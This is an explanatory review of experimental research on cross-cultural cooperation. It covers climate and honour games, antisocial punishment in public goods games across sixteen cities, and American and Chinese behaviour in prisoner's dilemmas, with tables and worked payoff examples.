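Suppose your partner pays in 8 units. If you also pay 8, the pot reaches 16 and you end up 7 units ahead. If you pay only 4, the pot reaches 12 and you end up 6 ahead. If you pay nothing, you gain nothing. Cheating a cooperator leaves you worse off than cooperating would, but you also don't benefit from cooperating with someone who pays nothing, so this is an assurance game.

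Here are the results for some of the societies, with the average rating people gave to how much others in their society value honour:

| Society | Honour rating | Share of money invested in cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 5.50 | 67% |
| Egypt | 6.03 | 67% |
| Morocco | 5.66 | 64% |
| United States | 4.44 | 61% |
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 61% |
| Lebanon | 5.64 | 60% |
| Japan | 4.50 | 57% |

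Egypt came last of 125 countries in the climate game but second of 13 in the honour study, just behind Türkiye, so the first result alone would have been a poor guide to the second. The samples differ, since people who join online panels are probably more educated and better connected than the average Egyptian. The games also differ, because Egyptians in the climate game had to give up money for a distant cause and neither player gained anything, whereas in the honour study they could make themselves and a compatriot richer.

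Societies and individuals higher in honour cooperated more and also competed more, but the effects were small. A society one standard deviation higher in honour was only 0.07 standard deviations more competitive. The link to cooperation also differed between parts of honour. People who personally cared about defending their family's reputation cooperated more, while people who valued self-promotion and retaliation cooperated less.

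People who spent more in the contest also tended to pay more into the common pot. Some of that may just reflect a willingness to spend whatever money the experimenters provide. Even so, the study gives no reason to think that more competitive societies will cooperate less.

The 13 societies, all between 57 and 67 percent, also differed much less than the countries in the climate game. This may be because of which societies were sampled, or because selfish and generous players in an assurance game often have reason to make the same choice. If the second explanation is right, cultural differences should shrink when cooperation is in each side's own interest, but one experiment is not enough to establish this.

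### What people expect from each other

The formula for the climate game implies that expectations should matter a good deal, and countries where people expected more cooperation did have more of it. Average expectations one standard deviation higher went with a cooperation rate about 7 percentage points higher. This could be because optimism leads people to cooperate, or because people who live among cooperators are right to expect cooperation.

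*Homo cooperans* (2026), a follow-up by the same team in *Science*, looked more closely at individuals, using 101,123 participants. On average, people expected 47 percent of their compatriots to cooperate, but 69 percent did, according to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026). People underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86 percent cooperated, while the average guess was under 48 percent.

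Pessimism on this scale could prevent a lot of cooperation. Someone who thinks their partner has a 47 percent chance of cooperating should cooperate only if the donation is worth at least $64 to them. If they knew the chance was 69 percent, $43 would be enough. So everyone who values the donation between $43 and $64 would defect because they underestimate how likely others are to cooperate.

The researchers tested whether they could reduce this pessimism by telling a randomly chosen group that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem. This raised both expectations and cooperation. The message may have worked partly by making people care more about the climate themselves, so the experiment isn't a pure test of expectations.

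The link between expecting others to cooperate and cooperating was very strong in Finland and much weaker in Egypt. Conditional cooperation seems more common among Finns, so reassurance that others will cooperate would probably have less effect in Egypt, at least in this game.

It is also unclear how general the pessimism is. In the honour study, people guessed that their partners would invest 60 percent of their money in cooperating, and the partners actually invested 62 percent. Perhaps people underestimate how much others will sacrifice for the climate, but predict fairly well how others will act when there is something to gain.

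### What do cooperative countries have in common?

Andre and colleagues compared their national rates with a long list of institutional and historical measures. The table converts some of their results into percentage points:

| If a country is one standard deviation higher in | its cooperation rate is on average | Variation between countries accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | 6 points higher | 25% |
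| Historical intensity of kinship | 6 points lower | 27% |
| Historical exposure to the Western Church | 6 points higher | 27% |
| Historical exposure to the Eastern Church | 3 points higher | 4% |
| Historical prevalence of infectious disease | 7 points lower | 33% |

Each row in the table has a theory behind it. Reliable courts make it safer to deal with strangers. People in large, tight-knit clans can rely on relatives and have less need to trust anyone else. The medieval Western Church prohibited marriage between cousins, which is supposed to have broken up such clans and forced people to cooperate more widely. The Eastern Church had a similar rule but enforced it less strictly, which fits the smaller figure in the table. Where infectious disease was common, avoiding outsiders was a sensible precaution.

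These theories may all be partly right, but the table cannot establish any of them. The percentages in the last column add up to 116, so the factors must overlap. Countries with strong courts also tend to be rich, to have loose kinship ties and to have suffered less from disease, so each factor's percentage includes some of the effect of the others. Cause could also run the other way, since people who cooperate readily may find it easier to build honest courts. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so 125 countries provide far fewer than 125 independent tests.

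Andre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between national cooperation and the logarithm of income per person. When they compared countries only with others on the same continent, the estimated link shrank by more than half. They do not claim to have found causes, and they note that these factors have probably shaped one another over centuries.

Some individual cases don't fit the theories either. Taiwan is among the three most cooperative places in the study, although the medieval Church had no presence there. Spadaro and colleagues tested several of the same ideas, including the rule of law, on their own data and found no support for any of them. But their national estimates may be unreliable, in which case they would have missed real relationships.

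Countries with similar cultures tend to have similar cooperation rates. Andre and colleagues measured cultural distance with an index built from more than a hundred World Values Survey questions, on topics such as family, religion, politics and obedience to the law. For each additional standard deviation of cultural distance between two countries, their cooperation rates were 4.2 points further apart. This is some evidence that the differences in the climate game are systematic, but the index covers too many subjects to give much idea of which part of culture is responsible.

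The most interesting evidence comes from Andre and colleagues, who compared migrant groups living in the same country but born in different ones. These groups have the same courts and government, so they probably brought any differences in behavior with them. The researchers used genetic and linguistic data to estimate how long ago the populations of their birth countries separated. For each standard deviation increase in that time, the difference between migrant groups was 1.5 points larger.

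That effect is small compared with the 2.5 points found when comparing whole countries. Some of the migrant groups had as few as five members, and people who emigrate are not typical of those who stay. The result suggests that upbringing or inherited custom has some lasting influence, but that much of the difference between countries does not persist after people move.

### What about China and the United States?

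Andre and colleagues interviewed 1,239 people in China and 404 in the United States, but they report the climate game results only as regional averages and a shaded map, without figures for either country. In the honour study, which did not include China, Americans invested 61 percent of their money in cooperating. In the 42-country prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate was 36 percent in China, compared with 39 percent in Brazil, 42 percent in Australia and 45 percent in Canada. None of these figures can substitute for a rate in the climate game, because results carry over poorly from one game to another.

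A country's cooperation rate can be far from its regional average, so the averages of 81 percent for North America and 66 percent for South and East Asia don't show that Americans are 15 points more cooperative than Chinese people. Taiwan's rate is about 25 points above the average for its region, a difference nearly as large as the gap between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Egypt's rate is 34 points below the average for its region. Because the averages weight countries by population, small places hardly affect them, and their rates could be almost anything.

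Taiwan would be no better a guide to China. The two share a written language and a good deal of history, but they have had very different governments for more than seventy years, and nobody knows how much of Taiwan's high rate is due to what they share.

*Replication Data for: Homo cooperans* (Falk, Boneva and colleagues, 2026), publicly released in June 2026, contains the individual decisions from all 125 countries. Anyone using it to calculate Chinese and American cooperation rates should apply the survey weights and exclude the half of the sample that received the message about climate change first, which the accompanying *Replication instructions* (2026) identify. Because every participant had a partner from the same country, the rates would show how often Chinese and American people cooperate with their compatriots, but not how they would treat each other.

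## How do societies differ in punishing, and what does punishment do?

In the games so far, a player who met a free-rider could do little except contribute less. Many experiments add a second step, in which players see what everyone contributed and can pay to punish someone by reducing their earnings. Students around the world punish free-riders to a similar extent. They differ much more in antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Where antisocial punishment is common, the option to punish raises contributions little or not at all and leaves people much poorer. Students in both Boston and Chengdu engaged in little antisocial punishment.

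### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues had students in 16 participant pools play the public goods game described earlier, in which each player starts with 20 tokens. In fixed groups of four, the students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, usually in that order. In the rounds with punishment, each player saw the others' contributions and could then give each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point took 1 token from the player who gave it and 3 from the player who received it. Everyone decided at the same time, and nobody learned who had punished them.

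Here are the average contributions in ten of the cities. The second column gives each city's rank among all 16 for antisocial punishment, from 1 (least) to 16 (most).

| City | Rank for antisocial punishment | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 3 | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Chengdu | 5 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 6 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
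| Copenhagen | 8 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 10 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 11 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Samara (Russia) | 13 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Athens | 15 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat (Oman) | 16 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Average contributions in the 16 cities ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens without punishment and from 5.7 to 18 with it, a range nearly twice as wide. Muscat contributed slightly more than Boston without punishment but little more than half as much with it. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to contribute less, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The cities hardly differed in how harshly students punished free-riders.

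Boston and Chengdu were both among the five cities with the least antisocial punishment, and in both the option to punish raised contributions a good deal. *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013), a review of research on antisocial punishment, notes that contributions in Boston jumped almost as soon as punishment became possible, while in Chengdu they climbed over the rounds. Chengdu had slightly less antisocial punishment than Zurich, and Athens had nearly the most, so the cities do not divide neatly into Western and non-Western.

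Suleiman and Samid (2021), in *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, went back to the same data and sorted the players by whom they punished:

| Share of players who punished | Boston | Chengdu | Athens | Muscat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 41% | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| only people who contributed less than they did | 45% | 58% | 23% | 12% |
| only people who contributed as much or more | 4% | 5% | 11% | 15% |
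| both | 11% | 27% | 55% | 63% |

About a third of the student players in both Chengdu and Zurich punished someone at least as generous as themselves, compared with a seventh in Boston and nearly four-fifths in Muscat. Far more players punished free-riders in Chengdu than in Boston, but this may only be because Boston had fewer free-riders to punish.

### One round in numbers

Suppose Dina contributes 20 tokens, and Emil, Farah and Goran contribute 10 each. The pool holds 50 tokens, and each player receives 0.4 × 50 = 20. Dina kept nothing, so she earns 20, while the others earn 30. Emil then gives Dina 4 deduction points, which cost him 4 tokens and her 12. In the next round, Dina contributes 10 like the others, and nobody punishes anyone.

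| | Earnings before punishment | Earnings after Emil punishes Dina | Earnings in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 20 | 8 | 26 |
| Emil | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| Farah | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Goran | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Whole group | 110 | 94 | 104 |

Even without punishment, Dina would have earned 26 tokens instead of 20 by cutting her contribution from 20 to 10. If she expects the same punishment the next time she contributes 20, that cut raises her earnings from 8 to 26. Emil pays 4 tokens to punish her, and if she drops to 10, he loses another 4 in every later round because the pool is smaller.

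By comparison, three players might each contribute 20 tokens and punish a fourth who contributes nothing. Free-riding gains the fourth player 12 tokens, as before, so 5 deduction points, which take away 15 tokens, are enough to make it unprofitable. Those points cost the three contributors 5 tokens in total. If the free-rider then starts contributing 20, each of the three earns 8 more tokens in every later round.

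### Why punish someone who contributes?

The obvious explanation for antisocial punishment is revenge. Players do not know who punished them, but free-riders can guess that it was probably a high contributor. In pooled data from all 16 cities, Herrmann and colleagues found that players who had just received deduction points spent more on antisocial punishment in the next round.

The evidence looks weaker when each city is analyzed separately. Suleiman and Samid point out that this link was statistically significant in only two of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, Samara and Seoul, but in five of the cities with little of it, including Boston. Some players do seem to take revenge, but revenge doesn't explain why Muscat had so much more antisocial punishment than Boston.

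Suleiman and Samid also ran an experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some groups stayed together, and others changed every round so that no two players met twice and no one could take revenge. Students spent about the same amount on punishing high contributors in both versions. The experiment had only 18 fixed groups and five sessions of changing groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

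Another possibility is that people dislike being outdone, or want to come out ahead of others. In the example, Emil began 10 tokens ahead of Dina and finished 18 ahead. Sylwester and colleagues argue that competition for status drives antisocial punishment, citing several experiments that varied the cost of punishing. In a Swiss experiment, antisocial punishment disappeared when punishing cost as much as it took from the target, so nobody could get ahead by punishing. But in an experiment with Dutch speakers, it still made up 13 percent of all punishment when punishing cost three times as much as it took from the target.

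When players could only reprimand each other, at no monetary cost to anyone, they reprimanded free-riders and left high contributors alone. This suggests that people who punish high contributors mainly want to reduce their earnings rather than tell them to behave differently. In an American experiment, however, participants voted to expel the most generous members of their group as well as the most selfish, so some people seem to object to unusual generosity itself.

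Suleiman and Samid favour a third explanation, that players who punished high contributors may have been enforcing a norm of contributing a middling amount. In every city, most of these players also punished low contributors, and they tended to contribute about half of their own tokens. Rivalry also fits this pattern, since someone who wants to finish ahead of everybody has reason to punish both high and low contributors.

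Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni arrived at a similar classification in *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment* (2020), using a statistical model that groups similar players. Thirty percent of players punished in both directions, 52 percent punished only free-riders and 18 percent never punished. In a 2019 working paper that divided the players slightly differently, Bruhin and colleagues found that about three-quarters stayed in the same category from the first half of the game to the second. This suggests a fairly steady habit, at least over ten rounds. Players who punished in both directions made up 44 to 59 percent of the Arabic-speaking and formerly communist pools, compared with 18 to 22 percent of the English-speaking, Protestant European and East Asian pools.

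The remaining explanations concern societies rather than individuals. Herrmann and colleagues measured norms of civic cooperation from surveys that ask how justifiable people think it is to evade taxes, claim benefits they are not entitled to, or dodge fares. They measured the rule of law with a World Bank index of how much people trust contracts, police and courts. Students did less antisocial punishment in countries with stronger civic norms and in those with a stronger rule of law, and each relationship held after controlling for the other. Students also punished free-riders more harshly where civic norms were stronger.

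Sylwester and colleagues note that antisocial punishment was also rarer in richer, more democratic and more individualistic countries. These traits overlap a great deal, so we cannot tell from 16 cities in 15 countries which of them matters. They also report a study in Russia in which university graduates and members of voluntary organisations punished antisocially more than other people did. We would expect the opposite if weak civic norms were the cause, although voluntary organisations in the former Soviet Union may differ from those elsewhere.

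Research outside the laboratory suggests that societies also differ in the kind of sanction they prefer. *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (Otto, 2026) covers 128 preindustrial societies and 272 regions of 46 present-day countries. Societies relied more on revenge if they valued honour highly and if they were more oriented to the long term. Otto contrasts the Pashtun tribes, whose code requires violent revenge, with Chinese clans, which historically excluded cheats from future dealings. Players in Herrmann and colleagues' game could not exclude anyone, so the game cannot measure a preference for exclusion over revenge.

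### How do people respond to punishment?

Dina reacted to punishment by contributing less, but the averages mostly don't show this reaction among real players. Sylwester and colleagues report that antisocial punishment was associated with lower contributions in the following rounds in only four of the 16 cities: Bonn, Minsk, Samara and Istanbul. Some high contributors may have assumed that whoever punished them wanted them to give even more.

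Antisocial punishment harms cooperation partly by weakening the effect of punishment on free-riders, who have little reason to contribute more if they may be punished anyway. In 11 cities, players who contributed less than average and received deduction points contributed significantly more in the next round. But the more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less these players raised their contributions for each point they received (rank correlation −0.87).

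Antisocial punishment can also reduce cooperation by discouraging people in advance. Herrmann and colleagues found that first-round contributions, made before anyone had been punished, were lower in cities where antisocial punishment was more common later in the game. Sylwester and colleagues describe a comparison of Russian and Swiss participants who played only once. Both groups accurately predicted the level of antisocial punishment. The option to punish raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Russia, mostly because the biggest Russian contributors gave less.

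Expecting punishment can also help cooperation. Suleiman and Samid found that when punishment became possible, the players who raised their contributions most were those who punished only free-riders and those who punished nobody. More than half of their increase came in the first round. They seem to have trusted that the threat of punishment would make others contribute. In textbook accounts, by contrast, punishment works by forcing free-riders to contribute.

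*Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) qualifies the findings of Herrmann and colleagues, who compared each target with the person who punished them. Andrews instead tested whether people who contributed more in absolute terms received more or less punishment. They received less in 14 of the 16 cities, and there was no clear relationship in the other two, Riyadh and Muscat. Even players who contributed nothing punished other free-riders more often than contributors.

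These findings are compatible. Suppose four players contribute 3, 5, 12 and 16 tokens, and the one who gave 3 punishes the one who gave 5. This counts as antisocial punishment, but the target gave less than the group's average of 9 and could sensibly take it as a reason to give more. Students in Athens therefore still had some incentive to contribute, but it was much weaker than in Boston, and the punishment itself was very expensive.

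People also respond to punishment by punishing. In Zurich, players punished nobody in 73 percent of cases when they had received no deduction points in the previous round, but in only 47 percent when they had received some. Some of those who had received points punished free-riders, but antisocial punishment also rose, by 14 percentage points.

In these games, players who want to retaliate have to guess who punished them. Other experiments add a stage for counter-punishment, in which players can punish those who punished them. Fear of retaliation could stop people from punishing free-riders at all, or players could waste their money on feuds. A treaty that authorises retaliation raises a similar worry. *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable* (Fu, Ji and colleagues) compared games with one stage of punishment with games in which players could also punish others for punishing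 or for failing to punish. Cooperation improved just as much with the extra stage. This is reassuring about counter-punishment in general, but it does not show what would happen in a place like Muscat, where players punished almost indiscriminately.

### Attitudes, expectations and punishment in four countries

The 16-city study did not measure what players expected of each other, so we cannot tell from it whether people in some cities were less willing to cooperate or just expected less cooperation from others. *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) measured both willingness and expectations. The researchers recruited 388 students at one university in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey, and excluded 28 who were not citizens of the country. Simon Gächter worked on both studies.

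The students first played a single round of the public goods game without punishment. They decided how much to contribute, filled in a contribution table of the kind Fischbacher and colleagues used in Zurich, and guessed how much the others would contribute. They then played a single round with punishment and new partners. A deduction point cost 1 token, as before, but took only 2 from the target, and players could give each other at most five points.

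| | Expected others to contribute (no punishment) | Contributed without punishment | Contributed with punishment possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.9 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| United Kingdom | 8.7 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Morocco | 6.2 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Turkey | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Conditional cooperation was the most common attitude in all four countries, and the proportion of conditional cooperators was similar. In the tables that students filled in, those in the United States and Britain would give 0.44 more tokens on average for each extra token that others gave, somewhat more than the 0.29 in Morocco and Turkey.

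Weber and colleagues estimated that, without punishment, expectations accounted for 37 percent of the gap in cooperation between the American and British students and the Moroccan and Turkish ones, and attitudes for 14 percent. With punishment, the estimates were 38 and 5 percent. Students in the two pairs of countries punished free-riders about equally, so differences in actual punishment cannot explain much of the gap.

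Expectations therefore account for more of the difference between countries than anything else the experiment measured. But about half of the gap remains unexplained, and the explanation fits Morocco much better than Turkey. Turkish students expected nearly as much from others as Americans did, yet contributed about a fifth less. It is also somewhat uncertain whether low expectations caused low contributions, because students stated their expectations after choosing their own contributions. Students who had decided to give little may then have guessed that others would do the same.

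But other evidence points the same way. Weber and colleagues cite a comparison of northern and southern Italy. People in both regions had similar attitudes to conditional cooperation, but northerners expected more from others. If expectations are the main problem, evidence that others are cooperating should help.

The option to punish raised contributions in the United States and Britain but not significantly in Morocco or Turkey. American and British students expected free-riders to be punished more than they were, so the threat of punishment seems to have mattered more than the punishment itself, as in the first round of the 16-city study.

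Contrary to the earlier work, antisocial punishment was close to zero in Morocco and Turkey, and slightly higher in the United States and Britain. This may be partly because the game had only one round, so players had nobody to take revenge on and no later rounds to influence. But researchers have found antisocial punishment in single-round games in Russia, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Punishment was also less damaging than in the 16-city study. The Turkish students all came from one university in Istanbul, so their result may depend on who happened to take part, as may the earlier result from that city. It would be unwise to treat any city's rank for antisocial punishment as a fixed trait of its country.

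### When does punishment leave people better off?

Higher contributions are worth having only if they produce more than the punishment costs. Without punishment, every token in the pool returns 1.6 tokens to the group, so average earnings are 20 + 0.6 × the average contribution. Suleiman and Samid report what each type of player earned with punishment, and weighting these figures by the number of players gives an average for each city:

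| City | Tokens earned per round without punishment | Tokens earned per round with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Copenhagen | 26.9 | 27.7 |
| Chengdu | 24.8 | 23.9 |
| Athens | 23.8 | 13.2 |
| Muscat | 26.0 | 11.0 |

On this calculation, punishment left players clearly better off only in Boston and Copenhagen. In Chengdu, contributions rose by nearly three-quarters, but the cost of punishing slightly outweighed the gain. Students in Muscat lost more than half their earnings while contributing the same amount as before. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) had already noted that punishment usually raises contributions but brings little or no net gain, because it is costly and people sometimes punish the wrong players.

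Ten rounds may be too few for a fair test. In the working paper by Bruhin and colleagues, average earnings with punishment rose by about 0.7 tokens a round until the last round, when players punished more again. Chengdu's small loss might well have become a gain in a longer game. The losses in Athens and Muscat were too large for a few more rounds to make up. Bruhin and colleagues also found that groups made up only of players who punished in both directions earned 15 tokens a round, while groups with no such players earned 25.5.

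The effect of punishment depends on the rules of the game as well as the players. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 7,100 people on 360 versions of the public goods game that varied in 14 design features. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent. The features also interacted. For example, how much a longer game helped depended on whether players could communicate. So a difference between two countries under one set of rules may shrink or grow under another.

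Even punishing contributors may occasionally be useful. *The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* argues that it can sustain cooperation when conditional cooperators punish people who cooperate whatever others do. Someone who never stops contributing gives free-riders no reason to change. Apart from this exception, the results across the cities and the reanalyses show fairly consistently that punishment helps when people aim it mainly at free-riders and the free-riders respond by contributing more, and that it does great harm when people aim it at everyone.

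## How do American and Chinese players behave, alone and with each other?

In recent prisoner's dilemma experiments, Americans cooperated about 10 percentage points more than Chinese players. An older comparison found the opposite. In the best recent experiment, the gap between the countries was smaller than the gap between women and men. Chinese players also seem to adjust more than Americans to what they expect their partner to do, which may matter more for an agreement than the difference in average cooperation.

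### Two experiments with opposite results

Hemesath and Pomponio (1998), in *Cooperation and Culture*, had Chinese undergraduates and students from an American college play prisoner's dilemmas for money, several times each with different partners. The Americans cooperated less than the Chinese students, as did a larger group that combined the Americans with foreign students from other market economies. Hemesath and Pomponio suspected that growing up in a market economy makes people more self-interested.

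Kuroda, Li and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation*. They recruited 321 students at Chapman University in California and 306 at Wuhan University, about half of them in December 2020 and the rest in March 2022. Each student made a single choice online, knowing only whether their partner was in their own country or the other one. These were the payoffs in tokens:

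| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 8, partner gets 8 | You get 2, partner gets 12 |
| **You defect** | You get 12, partner gets 2 | You get 4, partner gets 4 |

Defecting earns 4 extra tokens against a cooperator and 2 extra against a defector. About half the students cooperated anyway:

| Share who cooperated | With a partner in their own country | With a partner in the other country | Overall |
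|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 57.1% | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| Chinese | 47.2% | 46.9% | 47.1% |

The overall gap is 8.7 points, but allowing for sampling error, the true gap between these two groups of students could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. When the researchers separately tested students playing compatriots and students playing foreigners, the gap was not statistically significant in either group. At these rates, two Americans would both cooperate 33 percent of the time, two Chinese students 22 percent, and a mixed pair 26 percent.

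Women cooperated 57 percent of the time and men 42 percent, a wider gap than the one between the countries. Women made up 68 percent of the American sample and 57 percent of the Wuhan sample, but this explains little of the difference between the countries. If both samples had been half female, the Americans would still have cooperated almost 8 percentage points more often.

The stakes also differed. A token was worth $1 at Chapman and ¥1.60 in Wuhan, so Americans earned $13.67 on average and Chinese students about $3.45, a larger gap than differences in the cost of living would justify. But cooperating costs less when stakes are low, so if the lower stakes in Wuhan had any effect, they probably raised the Chinese cooperation rate.

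The two experiments may disagree because of who took part in the 1998 study. Kuroda and colleagues point out that its American participants were on a study-abroad programme, and students who choose to go abroad may not be typical. That study was also smaller, and could reliably detect only differences of 25 points or more. The real threshold is higher, because the 25-point figure treats each student's repeated choices as if they came from different people.

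Kuroda and colleagues also suggest that China's turn towards markets may have made its students less cooperative, applying the 1998 explanation to a later period. This is hard to reconcile with the fieldwork on fairness, in which people who bought more of their food made higher offers. It also conflicts with evidence, discussed below, that cooperation in China rose over those years. Differences in who took part are a simpler explanation.

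### Who misjudged whom?

After choosing, the students guessed what percentage of players from their partner's country had cooperated. They earned a small bonus if they came within 10 percentage points.

| Who guessed | About whom | Average guess | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese students | Chinese students | 57% | 47% |
| Chinese students | American students | 54% | 54% |
| American students | Chinese students | 57% | 47% |
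| American students | American students | 55% | 57% |

Both groups guessed about 55 percent whichever country they were guessing about. This was right for the Americans but too high for the Chinese, though neither group's overestimate was quite statistically significant. Durham University, where one of the researchers works, took the Americans' overestimate of the Chinese students as a sign that the two countries need to understand each other better, but the Chinese students overestimated their own compatriots by about as much.

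When the team first reported the experiment in July 2021, it said the Chinese students had underestimated the Americans. It then had only the first wave of data, with fewer than 80 students on each side of the mixed pairings, so chance alone could have shifted a cooperation rate by as much as 11 points. The second wave roughly doubled the sample, which is probably why the underestimate disappeared.

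### Expectations and attitudes

In this game, a selfish player has slightly more reason to defect if they expect cooperation, because defecting gains them 4 extra tokens against a cooperator and only 2 against a defector. But the students were more likely to cooperate when they expected cooperation. For every 10 points more cooperation a student expected, their own chance of cooperating was about 12 points higher in Wuhan and 6 points higher at Chapman. Both groups therefore included many conditional cooperators, but the link between expectations and behaviour was about twice as strong among the Chinese students.

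This makes it misleading to call either group simply more cooperative. In the regression that combines both countries, American and Chinese students of the same sex, with similar income and views, are equally likely to cooperate when they expect about 52 percent of players to do so. The American is more likely to cooperate if both expect 30 percent, and the Chinese student is if both expect 80 percent. As in the four-country experiment on punishment, the students stated their expectations after choosing, so their choices may have influenced their expectations. The researchers chose this order because asking for a prediction first can reduce cooperation.

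Kuroda and colleagues also asked how favourably the students viewed each country, on a scale from 1 to 5. Students who thought more highly of their own country cooperated less with foreigners, and students who thought more highly of the other country cooperated more with them. The evidence for both patterns is weak. The 2021 version of the paper reported no meaningful effect of attitudes. In the later version, the separate results for each country have implausibly small margins of error for samples of about 300. When the researchers combined the two countries, the link with opinions of one's own country was only marginally significant, and the link with opinions of the other country was not significant.

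There was also very little variation to analyze in Wuhan, where the average rating for China was between 4.8 and 4.9. Students took the survey after the game, which may have affected their answers. Chinese students who had just played an American rated the United States 3.0, compared with 2.7 among those who had played a compatriot.

### Favouring compatriots

The Chapman and Wuhan students treated foreigners almost exactly as they treated compatriots. This seems to contradict *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, the prisoner's dilemma study from the comparison with the climate game. Romano and colleagues found statistically significant national parochialism, meaning more cooperation with compatriots than with foreigners, in 39 of the 42 countries.

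Participants each made 12 decisions. In each one, they had 10 units of money and chose how much to pass to a partner, who received double that amount. The partner was a compatriot, someone from one of 16 other countries, or a person of unstated nationality. On average, people favoured compatriots by 0.22 standard deviations. The figure was 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China, among the highest of any country. But country explained only about 1 percent of the variation in how much individuals favoured compatriots, so China's high ranking deserves little weight.

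Liu, Choi and colleagues ran a similar game for real money in six societies, including the United States and China (*Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, 2023). Participants gave compatriots only about 3 to 6 percentage points more of their money than they gave foreigners. Kuroda and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only differences of 16 points or more between groups like theirs. The two studies are therefore probably compatible, since Kuroda's could have missed favouritism this small.

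Liu, Choi and colleagues mainly wanted to know what kind of person discriminates less. They sorted people by "global consciousness", a measure that combines identifying with all humanity, openness to other cultures and concern for people elsewhere. High scorers gave a foreign partner 56 percent of their money, while low scorers gave 45 percent. That gap is about as large as the one between Americans and Chinese people in the other experiments. About 80 percent of people were in the same category eight months later, so the trait seems fairly lasting.

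Favouritism also had more to do with helping compatriots than with harming foreigners. Romano and colleagues found that people expected more cooperation from compatriots, which partly explained the favouritism. When participants knew that the researchers would publish their choices under a pseudonym, they were more generous to everyone, but their favouritism was no stronger. One might expect it to be stronger if people mainly wanted to impress their own group.

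### Fear of being attacked first

A prisoner's dilemma gives players a reason to defect even if they trust each other. An experiment in *War or Peace?* (2017) removed that reason, leaving only the fear of what the other side might do. Students in the United States, China and Japan each had 30 seconds in which they could click a red button, with their partner's national flag on the screen. If neither player clicked, each American received $14. If someone clicked, the first to do so received $12 and the other got nothing. Payments in China and Japan followed the same pattern.

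Nobody gains by attacking a peaceful partner, so a selfish player should click only out of fear. Suppose you think there is a probability *p* that your partner will click, and that if you both click you are equally likely to be first. Waiting earns you 14 × (1 − *p*) on average, and clicking earns 12 × (1 − *p*/2). Clicking is better when *p* is above 25 percent. Here is what the students expected:

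| Share of players expected to strike | American partners | Chinese partners | Japanese partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| American students expected | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| Chinese students expected | 46% | 34% | 45% |
| Japanese students expected | 57% | 62% | 56% |

All these figures are above the threshold, so on their own expectations purely selfish students would have clicked every time. Many did not.

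Chinese students struck Americans 12 percentage points more often than they struck other Chinese students, and Japanese students 20 points more often. Americans struck all three groups about equally. The Chinese students were also the most trusting of their compatriots, although students in Wuhan had cooperated less than Americans in the prisoner's dilemma.

Most of the strikes seem to have been defensive. The researchers later let students who had clicked the red button switch to a blue one, which protected them while costing both players the same small amount. More than half switched, whichever country their partner came from. Fewer switched with foreign partners than with compatriots, so fear may not have been the only motive. Students from all three countries also said they would be unlikely to strike a partner who could not strike them.

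The Americans' even-handedness may have been limited to students at one East Coast university. In a second experiment, run during the 2016 presidential campaign, 127 American adults struck Chinese partners 8 points more often than Japanese ones. Before playing, each had watched one of two real CNN interviews about trade with China, both two or three minutes long. The gap was 13 points after the gloomier interview and 3 after the more hopeful one. This difference was only marginally significant, but if it is real, the choice of interview changed how Americans treated Chinese partners by about as much as a partner's nationality changed the Chinese students' behaviour.

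### Wrong expectations about foreigners

If people act on what they expect from foreigners, it matters whether their expectations are accurate. In 2016 Angela Dorrough and Andreas Glöckner had people from six countries, including the United States but not China, play prisoner's dilemmas knowing only their partner's nationality. People's expectations of their partner predicted their own cooperation better than anything else the researchers measured. People in different countries largely agreed about which nationalities were cooperative, but the nationalities they expected to cooperate more tended to cooperate less.

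*Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (Yang, Liu and Chen, 2025) reports 12 studies in which 2,615 participants consistently overestimated how far other people hold zero-sum beliefs, that one side can gain only what the other loses. Those who overestimated this cooperated less, both in abstract games and in more everyday situations. Yang and colleagues attribute the mistake to thinking of others in the abstract, as purely self-interested agents. The studies concerned other people in general, but the mistake might be worse with foreigners, whom most people know only in the abstract.

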